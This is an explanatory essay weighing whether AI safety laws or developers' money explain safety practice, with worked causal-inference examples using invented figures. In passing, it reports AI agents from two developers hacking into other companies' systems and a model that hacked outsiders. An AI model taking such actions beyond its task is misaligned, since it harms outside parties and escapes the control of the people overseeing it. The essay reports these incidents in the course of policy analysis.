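# Does AI safety regulation make developers safer, or does safety follow their resources?

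## Two explanations for why some AI developers are safer

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, differ widely in how they handle risk. Some test whether a new model could help a hacker or a bioweapon builder before they release it, publish the results, and occasionally hold the model back. Others publish little and show no sign of a working safety team.

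One explanation is that laws and commitments make developers careful, and the less careful ones lag because rules are missing or weak. The other is that care depends on resources, because a developer with revenue, staff and a lead over its rivals can run tests and accept delays that a struggling one cannot. If resources explain most of the difference in safety between developers, a new law may only write down what rich companies already do. But if rules matter more, lawmakers who wait for companies to grow rich enough to be careful will waste years.

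The European Union regulates AI far more heavily than the United States does, yet the leading European developer, Mistral of France, came last of nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has seven outside experts grade companies on their safety work for the index. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all American or American-owned, came top. FLI calls this "European dissonance".

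The ranking is not a sound basis for judging European law. The EU's AI Act binds any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever its headquarters, so Anthropic and OpenAI must comply with it just as Mistral must. FLI also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, two months before the European Commission gained the power to fine model developers.

### The case that rules are missing

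Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads FLI, told AFP that Mistral's result disappointed him because Europe had been a leader in AI safety, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. He still blames the industry's trouble on a lack of binding rules. He told Axios that voluntary promises alone do not make the industry safe enough, as reported by 민 (2026) in *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*.

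According to the argument for regulation, caution takes time and reduces sales. A developer that is cautious when its competitors aren't loses ground to them, so it keeps its safety promises only until they become expensive. A rule that binds every developer removes this disadvantage.

Events in 2026 gave this view some support. In February Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, the published document that sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do at each level of danger. The old version required the company to pause training if a model's capabilities exceeded the company's ability to control them. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the new version dropped this requirement and that Anthropic cited competition and the anti-regulatory mood in Washington. FLI found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided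 similar pledges. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) notes on the Chinese developers partly support the argument that regulation makes developers safer. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have no published safety framework, and FLI attributes their ratings largely to Chinese regulation and hardly at all to their own initiative. Yet DeepSeek scored well below the other two under the same national rules, so something besides those rules also affected the ratings. FLI is also a party to this dispute, since it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI rules early in 2026.

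### The case that safety needs a leading position

A blunt statement of the resources view is a remark attributed to Anthropic, "you can't do safety from second place". Both the attribution and the exact wording rest on Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, who included the remark in a list of complaints about the company in October 2026. The list, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in his newsletter, places the remark after a White House accord on AI of 29 September but doesn't name the speaker. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled that episode better. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic CEO cites AI benefits and risks after White House meeting* quotes a milder remark that Amodei made to reporters there, "we can win safely if we do this right".

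Amodei's considered position is easier to document, and it is a different claim. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which one company shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them under pressure from recruits, customers and the press. For instance, he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. In his October reply to Calvin, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) and reprinted by Mowshowitz, he argued that this strategy is far more effective when the company setting the example is at the frontier. A month later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) repeated the point and added that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. These arguments concern influence over competitors and leave open whether a developer in fourth place can keep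 its own models safe.

The better evidence for this is that a lead lets a developer delay a release to make it safer. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, in February 2026, but limited them to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until stronger safeguards were ready in June. Amodei thinks the delay used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The same delay would have pushed a developer with no lead further behind. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, by the pseudonymous essayist CA23 (2026), attributes a bolder version of the plan to Anthropic, in which it races to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pauses and uses its lead to work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. CA23 considers the plan deeply flawed, partly because the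 lead will probably be less than a month.

Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* emphasizes Amodei's concession that a developer can race to the top from second place. Amodei also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Money isn't enough to make a developer safe, either. Meta is among the richest companies in the world and got a D+ from FLI's panel, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, failed.

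Anthropic's February retreat fits both explanations equally well. The company may have retreated because no law backed its promise, or because its lead was too small for it to pause. Anthropic seems to hold both views. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) judged that no lab had pushed harder for regulation, citing Anthropic's support for state laws and its proposal for a regulator, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, that would screen advanced models before release.

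### The sceptics

Others suspect that safety rules mainly protect the companies that ask for them. Economists use the term regulatory capture for an industry bending regulation to its own benefit. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the charge but disagreed, judging Clark and Amodei sincere. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) gives the economic argument that large firms absorb compliance costs and shape common standards more easily than newcomers do. In a CNBC interview relayed by Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026), Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch,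 called the American safety debate a cover for his rivals' "negligence".

Whether incumbents sincerely support regulation matters little here, because a law that suits them may still make them test more. The sceptics usefully add that wealth can influence regulation, which the other two camps tend to leave out. Their claim about newcomers fits existing American laws badly, because California's heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. It would fit better if a later law extended those duties to all developers.

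### What counts as regulation, resources and safety

The strength of a regulation depends on what its text obliges developers to do, which developers and models it covers, and how it is enforced, meaning whether anyone checks compliance and what the penalty is for a breach. The September accord is an example of weak text. In *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Homeland Security News Wire), a former negotiator for the US committee that reviews foreign investment points out that the accord says what the signatories "believe" each company "should" do, so no one could ever show that a company had breached it. A rule can be strong in one respect and weak in another. For its first year, the EU's regime for AI models had detailed text and wide coverage but no fines.

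Resources are a developer's revenue, capital, compute (the processing power it can use) and skilled staff. They are different from a lead over rivals, because every developer can grow richer at once but they can't all be ahead. People who favour the resources explanation often conflate the two.

Safety practice is what a developer does to reduce risk, such as testing, safeguards, security, safety research, and incident reporting. A safety outcome is the harm or near-harm that occurs. The public cares about outcomes, but researchers mostly study practice because it is better documented. Severe outcomes are rare, and the company involved may be the only one that knows about them. A developer that monitors its models closely will also find and report more incidents than one that doesn't, so a low count may reflect either good safety or poor monitoring.

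People can disagree about an incident even after it becomes known. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic told Congress that cases in which its model Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later walked back the letter. Sometimes developers don't know how their systems were used. FLI recounts that Amodei, when pressed about his company's possible part in a deadly military strike, conceded that he did not know how the system had been used.

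Safety practice is also hard to measure. FLI warns that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for it. A model's absence from the market may not reflect its developer's caution either. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, so an observer who attributed the model's absence to Anthropic's restraint would have been mistaken.

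### The rules in question

| Rule | Coverage | Dates | Main duties and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Any provider on the EU market; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations of training compute | Duties from 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026; older models have until 2 August 2027 | Documentation for most models; testing, risk mitigation, security and incident reports for systemic-risk models; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
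| EU Code of Practice | Developers that choose to sign | Publication on 10 July 2025 | A recognised way to show compliance with the Act; includes a safety framework for systemic-risk models |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force from 1 January 2026 | Published safety framework, transparency and incident reports, whistleblower protection; up to $1 million per violation |
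| New York RAISE Act | Close to California's thresholds, after amendments in 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Published framework; incident reports within 72 hours; up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |

Illinois SB 315 is another of these state measures on frontier models. Developers have also made voluntary commitments: those the Biden administration obtained in 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit, and the White House accord of September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. It calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee all of this, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

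### Why the two causes are entangled

Suppose an analyst finds that developers under SB 53's fullest duties test their models better than other developers do. The law imposes those duties only on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Revenue is therefore a possible confounder, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so produces a misleading correlation. The compute thresholds have a similar effect, since only a well-funded company can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

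Rich developers also help write the rules. Amodei says Anthropic played "a key role" in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, confirmed that the company had shared draft bill text with a few congressional offices (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic has also given $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

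Companies that help write a rule are likely to propose things they already do. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* noted that the signatories had already adopted some of the accord's measures in some form or promised them before. The accord suggests turning its steps into law over time. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* observes that the signatories would then have demonstrated compliance before the law took effect. Near-perfect compliance on the first day would not show whether the law had changed anyone's behaviour.

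The same event can also change both laws and companies' behavior. The accord came after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, had hacked into other companies' systems. Government pressure can also push companies to be less cautious. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the same week that the Defense Secretary threatened to cancel a $200 million contract unless the company rolled back its safeguards. Duffy and Eadicicco could not establish whether the two were connected.

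Mythos is the clearest case. According to Alberto's *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, Mythos's hacking ability was the main reason the Trump administration began planning a federal review of new models. The same ability led Anthropic to delay the release and strengthen its cyber safeguards. If the review had become law that spring, the improvement in safeguards by June would have looked like an effect of the law.

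## How to separate the effect of rules from the effect of money

Anyone who credits a law with a developer's caution is making a comparison, either with another developer or with the same one in an earlier year. Other things usually differ as well, as they did in the Mythos case. Economists keep track of rival causes by giving each its own term in an equation:

S = βR + γW + firm effect + year effect + error

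S is a developer's safety practice in a given year, for instance its score on a ten-point index. R is the regulation that binds it that year, recorded either as 0 or 1 or as a measure of strictness. W (for wealth) is its resources. The unknowns are β, the number of points by which practice improves when regulation rises by one unit and resources stay the same, and γ, the improvement from one more unit of resources under the same rules. People who think regulation makes developers careful expect a large β, and people who think money does expect a large γ, but both could be large.

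The firm effect covers anything about a developer that stays constant over the years, such as its founders' outlook. The year effect covers anything that affects all developers at once, such as a new testing method or a public scare about hacking. The error term covers everything else, including mistakes in measuring S.

In this form, the equation assumes that a rule has the same effect on every developer and that the effects of rules and money don't depend on each other. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, since a law that requires tests may achieve more at a company that can afford testers. The equation is still good enough to show how estimates go wrong. All figures in the examples below, including the developers' scores, are invented.

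### What happens when the analyst ignores money

Suppose β is 0.2 and γ is 0.5. Suppose also that richer developers face more regulation, so that W rises by 0.6 for each unit of R. An analyst has no data on resources and runs a regression (the standard method of fitting such an equation to data) with R alone. Putting 0.6R in place of W shows what the regression will find:

S = 0.2R + 0.5 × 0.6R + … = 0.5R + …

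The regression estimates the effect of rules at 0.5, but 0.3 of that comes from money. Economists call this 0.3 omitted-variable bias. It equals the effect of the omitted variable on the outcome, multiplied by how much the omitted variable changes with the included one. Statisticians call the same result Cochran's formula (*Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding*, 2022).

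An analyst who studies money and ignores regulation makes the same mistake in reverse. If R rises by 0.4 for each unit of W in the same data, the regression gives the effect of money as 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.58 instead of 0.5. So each camp can overstate the effect of its own cause without being dishonest.

The formula gives the direction of the error even when nobody has measured W. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes how researchers informally "sign the bias" by reasoning about the two associations. Under a law like California's SB 53, which places its heaviest duties on companies with high revenue, both associations are probably positive, so the law will look more effective than it is. If rules were strictest where developers are poorest, W would fall as R rose. With a figure of −0.6 for that relationship, the regression estimate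 would be 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and a helpful law would look harmful. The Future of Life Institute's "European dissonance" could lead to this mistake, because Mistral has far less money than the leading American developers.

Researchers can also use sensitivity analysis to estimate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to overturn a result. A widely used version, which Cinelli and Hazlett published in 2020, calculates what share of the unexplained variation in regulation, and what share of it in safety, the confounder would need to account for. If a confounder half as important as revenue could erase the estimated effect of regulation, the result is weak evidence that regulation makes developers safer.

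### Why controlling for money may not be enough

Researchers can control for W by measuring it and including it in the regression. In the example, this would recover the true value of 0.2. With real developers, it can fail because they differ from the example.

Regulation can change a developer's wealth, which makes the effects of rules and money hard to separate. Compliance costs money, but a law may also win customers' trust or keep competitors out. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) formally models companies that choose how much to spend on safety. In the model, a minimum safety standard does not reduce that spending, but it can raise or lower industry profit. Econometricians call a variable such as wealth a "bad control" if the law influences it and it influences the outcome.

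Suppose the resources (W) of regulated developers would have grown by 1.0 unit without a law, and compliance costs cut this to 0.8. Unregulated developers grow by 0.4. With β at 0.2 and γ at 0.5, the law improves practice by 0.2 directly and worsens it by 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 through lost resources, so its full effect is 0.1. An analyst who ignores W sees practice rise by 0.6 among regulated firms (0.2 from the law and 0.4 from growth) and by 0.2 among the others, and reports 0.4. An analyst who controls for W as it stood after the law reports 0.2, which is correct only as the law's effect at a given level of resources. Neither analyst finds the full effect of 0.1, which a legislator needs to know what passing the law achieved.

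Most economists drop bad controls. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (Caetano, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) shows that both dropping and including them produces biased estimates of the full effect. One of the paper's solutions is to control for the variable's value from before the law. In the example, the analyst would compare each regulated developer with unregulated ones that were equally rich at the start. If those unregulated developers then grew by 1.0, their practice would have improved by 0.5. Subtracting this from the regulated developers' 0.6 gives the correct effect of 0.1.

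This works if developers with equal starting wealth would have grown alike without the law, which is a strong assumption in an industry where revenue can multiply within a year. The choice of method can also change the estimate. When Caetano and colleagues studied how losing a job affects earnings, with occupation as the bad control, their methods gave effects roughly 30% smaller than the two usual approaches did. They also warn that in some applications none of the available assumptions is plausible, and then the data cannot identify the effect.

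Analysts can't control for factors nobody has measured, such as safety culture. A company whose leaders worry about catastrophe may hire more safety staff, sign up to voluntary codes, and attract investors and customers who share the worry. Its culture would then raise S, R and W together. The firm effect would account for a culture that never changed, but if the culture changes in the same year as the law, the estimated effect of the law will include the effect of the culture change.

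Safety may also bring in revenue. A bank might pay more for a model that doesn't leak its data, and a scandal might drive customers away. Direct evidence of this for AI developers is hard to find. The closest is a remark in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a Columbia University meeting, that reputational risk is often a key motive for safety measures where rules are unsettled. If companies are right to fear for their reputations, a regression will overstate γ by treating revenue that safety brought in as a cause of that safety. Its estimate of β will then be wrong too. In the first example, an analyst who overstates γ as 0.7 would estimate the law's effect as only 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.08.

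Researchers need regulation or money to change for a reason unrelated to the developer's other characteristics, because adding control variables won't solve these problems. They have four main designs for finding or creating such a change.

### Random assignment

In an experiment, a lottery decides which developers a rule binds, and the estimate is a difference between two averages:

effect = average S of regulated firms − average S of the other firms

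If a lottery decides which firms a rule applies to, their revenue and culture don't affect the choice. With enough firms, the regulated and unregulated groups will therefore be much alike in both, and also in characteristics nobody has measured.

A regulator could separate the effects of rules and money by drawing lots twice. Suppose it assigns a strict audit in one draw and a grant worth one unit of resources in the other, among twenty developers. Five developers get neither and average 5.0 on the practice index. The five with only the audit average 5.2, the five with only the grant 5.5, and the five with both 5.7. The audit adds 0.2 and the grant adds 0.5, whether or not a developer also gets the other. If the developers with both had averaged 6.5 instead, the regulator would have learned that money and rules reinforce each other.

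The design requires that firms be chosen for audit at random and that auditing one firm not change what the others do. It also needs a fair number of firms. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, point out that when only one unit is treated, any yes-or-no characteristic that varies across units will be unbalanced between the treated and untreated groups. For example, if the only audited developer is American, the audited group is entirely American even though some of the other developers are not.

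### Difference-in-differences

Legislatures don't hand out laws by lottery, so researchers often compare changes over time. Difference-in-differences takes the change in the group a law affects and subtracts the change in an unaffected group over the same period:

effect = (regulated after − regulated before) − (unregulated after − unregulated before)

Subtracting each group's starting point removes the firm effect, so it doesn't matter if the regulated developers were always more careful. Subtracting the unregulated group's change from the regulated group's change then removes the year effect.

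The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the law. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) gives the example of American states that expanded Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. The assumption there is that insurance coverage would have changed equally in these states and the others if none had expanded Medicaid.

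The firms in the compliance-cost example fail this test. Suppose the regulated developers' safety scores rose from 4.0 to 4.6 and the others' rose from 3.0 to 3.2. The formula gives an effect of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The true effect is 0.1, because the regulated developers were getting richer faster and would have improved by 0.5 without the regulation. This is a serious concern for any study of AI laws that compares rich developers with poor ones.

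Whether trends are parallel can also depend on the unit of measurement, as the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) explains. Suppose that after a law takes effect, regulated developers go from publishing 40 safety tests to 60, while unregulated developers go from 10 to 15. The law's estimated effect is 15 tests if the analyst compares counts, but zero if the analyst compares percentage growth, because both groups grew by 50%. The analyst has to decide which scale makes the comparison fair, and can't do so using data from after the law.

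Developers may also act before a law takes effect. For instance, they could read New York's RAISE Act months before its duties start. If a law improves practice by 0.4 in total, but regulated developers make 0.3 of that improvement while preparing for it, a study with a baseline just before the start date will measure only 0.1. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) gives conditions under which the standard formula yields the true effect minus a bias term of this kind.

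An earlier baseline helps, but it leaves more time for the groups to diverge for other reasons. Researchers usually check for this by comparing the groups in the years before the law. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) shows that this check is ambiguous because a gap that opens before the law's start date could come from early compliance, from trends that were never parallel, or from both. It proposes setting a limit on how large the effect of early compliance could plausibly be and working out what that implies for the trends.

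A law can also affect the comparison group, which is called spillover. The standard method assumes, as Caetano and colleagues note, that a unit's outcome does not depend on whether other units receive the treatment. But AI developers watch each other closely, and Amodei's "race to the top" depends on spillover. If a law improves regulated developers by 0.4 and the others copy half of that improvement, the estimate falls to 0.2. A law that changed the whole industry equally would appear to have no effect. Spillover can also make a law look more effective than it is, if unregulated rivals cut corners and win business from developers that must comply.

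### Regression discontinuity

Many laws apply only above a threshold. A regression discontinuity design compares units just above the threshold with units just below it. *The Regression Discontinuity Design* (2019) ranks it among the most credible ways to study causes without an experiment. Each unit has a score, such as revenue, and the treatment starts at a known cutoff. If the relationship is a straight line, the analyst fits

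S = a + τT + b × (score − cutoff) + error

where T is 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it. The term with b captures the ordinary tendency of practice to improve with revenue, and τ (tau) is the jump at the cutoff.

Suppose a law binds developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Below that cutoff, safety scores rise gradually with revenue, and the fitted line reaches 4.8 at the cutoff. Above it, the line starts at 5.1, so the estimated effect of the law is 0.3. Money can hardly explain the jump, because a developer with $505 million in revenue is barely richer than one with $495 million. The design helps separate the effect of rules from that of resources because it holds resources (W) nearly constant without a model of how money affects safety.

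The key assumption is continuity, which means that everything that influences practice, apart from the law, changes smoothly at the cutoff. A second law with the same threshold would violate this assumption, and so would developers choosing which side of the threshold they fall on. *Placebo Discontinuity Design* (2025) gives an example from schools, where a grade must open an extra class once enrolment passes a certain number. Skilled administrators who know the number may inflate enrolment to get the class, and then the schools just above the cutoff have better administrators as well as smaller classes. An AI developer could do the reverse and postpone a contract to stay at $490 million.

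This kind of avoidance causes bunching, a pile-up of units just below the cutoff. *Designing Discontinuities* (2023) uses the standard check, the McCrary test, which looks for a sudden change in the number of units at the cutoff. The test needs many units to work well.

The analyst must also choose a bandwidth, which is how far from the cutoff a firm can be and still be included. A wide bandwidth includes firms with very different resources, but a narrow one may leave almost no firms to compare. Either way, the estimate applies only at the cutoff. A jump of 0.3 at $500 million does not show how the same duties affect a company with revenue in the tens of billions, which probably had a testing team already.

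### Instrumental variables

An instrument is a variable that shifts the suspected cause and affects the outcome through that cause alone. The usual method of using one, two-stage least squares, has two steps. The analyst first predicts regulation from the instrument Z:

predicted R = π₀ + π₁Z

In the second step, the analyst regresses safety practice on the predicted values of regulation instead of the actual ones. The predictions contain only the variation in regulation that Z explains. If Z is unrelated to the developers' wealth or culture, the predictions are also unrelated to them.

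With a yes-or-no instrument, the whole procedure reduces to a ratio:

β = (difference in S between the two values of Z) ÷ (difference in R between them)

Suppose some regional legislatures adopt strict AI rules because the parties that favour them narrowly won a close election. Half the developers in those regions face strict rules, compared with a fifth elsewhere, so R differs by 0.3. Practice scores differ by 0.06, so the estimated effect of strict rules is 0.06 ÷ 0.3 = 0.2. We divide by 0.3 because the election changed the rules for only three in ten developers.

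Z must affect R, which econometricians call relevance. Z must also be as good as random and affect S only through R, and this last requirement is called the exclusion restriction. Suppose the winning parties also subsidise computing, which gives local developers 0.12 more units of resources. Practice then improves by a further 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06, and the estimated effect of the rules doubles to 0.4. With a single instrument, the data would look the same if the rules really were twice as effective, so the researcher has to defend the exclusion restriction by argument.

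#### Two suspects need two instruments

If both regulation and money are suspect, one instrument won't do. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, states the rule that there must be at least as many instruments as suspect causes, because otherwise infinitely many answers fit the data. The reason is ordinary algebra. Say the election raises R by 0.3, W by 0.1 and S by 0.11. Then

0.3β + 0.1γ = 0.11

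The true values, 0.2 for β and 0.5 for γ, satisfy this equation, but 0.3 for β and 0.2 for γ also satisfy it, and they would make rules more important than money. A second instrument can show which pair is correct. Suppose some developers receive a windfall unrelated to regulation that raises W by 0.4, and their practice improves by 0.2. Then γ must be 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the first equation gives 0.2 for β.

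The two instruments must also move R and W in different proportions. A bigger election swing that raised R by 0.6 and W by 0.2 would only double both sides of the same equation. An analyst also can't get two effects out of one yes-or-no variable by processing it differently. According to *Potential weights and implicit causal designs in linear regression* (2024), an instrument with two values supports one coefficient, one with three values supports two, and so on.

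Econometricians are wary of the two-instrument version. Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) left such studies out of their review, *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, partly because they found the exclusion restriction hard to justify in them. Another objection is that the coefficients are hard to interpret if effects differ across units. *The Cascade Identity* (2026) accepts this as the prevailing view and finds an exception for systems that ration a fixed number of places, such as university admissions, but AI regulation is not such a system.

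#### Weak instruments

An instrument that barely moves the cause gives an unreliable estimate, because the difference in the outcome is divided by that small movement. Suppose the election had raised R by only 0.02. If β is 0.2, practice should differ by 0.004. A chance difference of 0.02 in either direction, too small to notice in most data, would change the estimate to 1.2 or −0.8. Lal and colleagues call this a "divide-by-zero" problem.

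A weak instrument also pulls the estimate back towards the biased figure from ordinary regression, which is 0.5 in the running example. Researchers therefore check the F-statistic from the first step, which measures how well the instrument predicts the cause, and by convention want it above 10. According to *A statistician's guide to weak-instrument-robust inference in instrumental variables regression* (2025), meeting this threshold with one instrument and one cause means that, in large samples, the remaining bias is at most a tenth of the ordinary regression's bias, or 0.03 in the example. Intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time do so at least 85% of the time.

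There is reason to be suspicious of published instrumental-variable estimates. Lal and colleagues re-ran 70 instrumental-variable designs from 67 political science articles. The instrumental estimate was larger than the ordinary regression estimate in 68 of the 70 designs, and at least five times larger in 24, even though researchers generally use instruments because they fear that ordinary regression exaggerates an effect. At least 11% of the designs had weak instruments. Lal and colleagues attribute most of the inflation to instruments that were weak and also either weren't really random or affected the outcome by another route. Among designs that used real experiments, they found almost no link between a weak instrument and an inflated estimate, which supports their explanation.

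#### Whose effect is it?

Even a strong and valid instrument measures the effect only for firms whose behavior it changed. A developer that would have tested its models under any rules contributes nothing to the estimate. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) derives this result for the two-stage method, where each unit's weight depends on how far the instrument shifted its treatment.

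In an example with three developers, the instrument raises regulation by 0.6 at the first, where a unit of regulation improves practice by 0.1. It raises regulation by 0.3 at the second, where the effect is 0.4. It doesn't change regulation at the third, where the effect would be largest, at 0.9. The estimate is (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.4) ÷ 0.9 = 0.2, while the plain average of the three effects is about 0.47. A government relying on such a study could give up on a rule that would have worked very well on the developer it worried about most.

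### Judging a result from nine developers

The Future of Life Institute's July index covered nine companies, and most statistical tests are designed for far more. Alvarez and colleagues simulated what happens with a single treated unit, 100 untreated ones and no real effect. A standard test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time raised one 84% of the time. The regression fits the single treated unit perfectly, so the formula for uncertainty treats that unit's outcome as if chance had no effect on it. With five treated units, the false alarm rate was still 15%.

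A permutation test avoids the formula. If a law binds one of nine developers, the analyst calculates a difference-in-differences estimate for that developer, then repeats the calculation as if the law had bound each of the other eight instead. If the law had no effect on any developer, the real estimate is as likely to rank first as last. The one-sided p-value is the share of all nine estimates, including the real one, that are at least as large as the real one.

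The smallest possible p-value is 1/9, or about 0.11. If no other developer improved by more than one point, the p-value is 0.11 whether the regulated developer improved by three points or thirty. The customary threshold for statistical significance is 0.05, so no effect, however large, could be statistically significant. According to Alvarez and colleagues, a study with one treated unit needs at least ten untreated units to reach the 10% level and at least twenty to reach the 5% level.

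Having more regulated developers quickly lowers the smallest p-value the permutation test can produce. There are 84 ways to pick three developers out of nine, so with three regulated developers the minimum is about 0.012. But laws bind whole jurisdictions, so treatment comes in clusters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) describes how to run the test in this case, which requires reshuffling whole clusters. If the three regulated developers are all Chinese and the other six all American, there are only two clusters to reshuffle. The EU's AI Act raises a different problem because it binds every developer that sells in Europe and may leave none for comparison.

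A permutation test checks the claim that the law affected no developer at all, which is stricter than the claim that its average effect was zero. It also treats the developers as interchangeable apart from the law. If the regulated developer is a small company whose score varies widely from year to year, its change will often be the largest by chance, and the test will produce too many false positives.

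Statisticians have proposed ways around these limits. *Inference with a single treated cluster* (2020) offers a test that doesn't need interchangeable clusters. Hagemann (2018) reports in *Placebo inference on treatment effects when the number of clusters is small* that his method performs well with as few as three treated and three untreated clusters, provided that each is large. AI developers may not meet that condition, because each supplies about one safety score a year. *Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) reshuffles the time periods as well as the treatment, which yields many more combinations. This looks hard to defend for AI, because it would treat 2023 and 2026 as interchangeable.

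A p-value of 0.11 from nine developers is not evidence that a law failed. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that holding regulation to too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, and that AI rules should first aim to produce better evidence. A government that insisted on the 5% level here would have rejected the study before anyone collected the data, because no result could have met that level.

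## What formal models predict

A comparison of only nine or so developers will show some patterns by chance, so it helps to know in advance which patterns each explanation predicts. In formal models, researchers make assumptions about what companies want and use algebra to work out how they would behave. None of the models below measures a real developer.

### A minimum standard and a budget limit

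Suppose a developer spends s on safety, and an accident would cost it D. The chance of an accident is exp(−s), which is 100% with no spending, 37% at one unit and 14% at two. The developer chooses s to make its expected total cost as small as possible:

s + D × exp(−s)

The developer keeps spending until one more dollar would prevent one dollar of expected loss. That happens at s = ln D, the natural logarithm of D.

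A developer with D = 5 spends 1.6 on safety and has a 20% chance of an accident. With D = 20, it would spend 3.0 and have a 5% chance. Its spending nearly doubles, but falls from 32% to 15% of what it stands to lose. If richer developers have more to lose, they will look more careful when analysts compare total spending, but less careful when analysts divide spending by company size.

Now suppose a law requires every developer to spend at least 2. The first developer raises its spending by 0.4, and its chance of an accident falls from 20% to 14%. This costs it less than 0.1 overall, because lower expected losses offset most of the extra spending. The second developer already spends more than 2, so it changes nothing. Both developers would have complied with a minimum of 1.5 without changing their spending.

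A budget limit changes these results. Suppose the second developer wants to spend 3.0 on safety but has only 2.5 available for it and can't borrow. It spends all 2.5, and if an investor gives it more money, the first 0.5 also goes into safety and the rest goes elsewhere.

Suppose the first developer has only 1.2 and spends all of it on safety. A law that requires 2 adds nothing by itself, because the developer can't comply and must break the law or leave the market. A grant of 0.8 without the law raises its spending by 0.4, to 1.6, and the developer keeps the rest. With both the grant and the law, it spends 2, an increase of 0.8. A regression that only adds the effect of rules to the effect of money would miss this interaction.

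The model assumes that the developer knows its potential loss and how well safety spending works. It also leaves out competitors.

### Firms that can't pay for the harm they cause

D is the loss the developer itself would bear, which can be much smaller than the harm it does to others. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed one reason for the gap. A court can't collect more than a firm owns, so a firm with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of harm as if it did only $30,000. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, then spend too little on running it safely.

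In the example above, suppose an accident at either developer would do 20 of harm to other people. A developer with assets of 20 or more would pay for all of it, so it spends 3.0 on safety, which is also the best amount for society. A developer with assets of 5 can lose at most 5, so it acts as if D were 5 and spends 1.6, even though it could afford 3.0.

The resources view has two versions that call for different policies. If the poorer developer is judgment-proof, meaning it couldn't pay all the damages it might owe, raising its assets from 5 to 6 raises its safety spending by only about 0.2, but a legal minimum works well because the developer can afford to comply. If the developer is short of cash, it may spend the whole extra unit on safety, but a legal minimum may drive it out of business.

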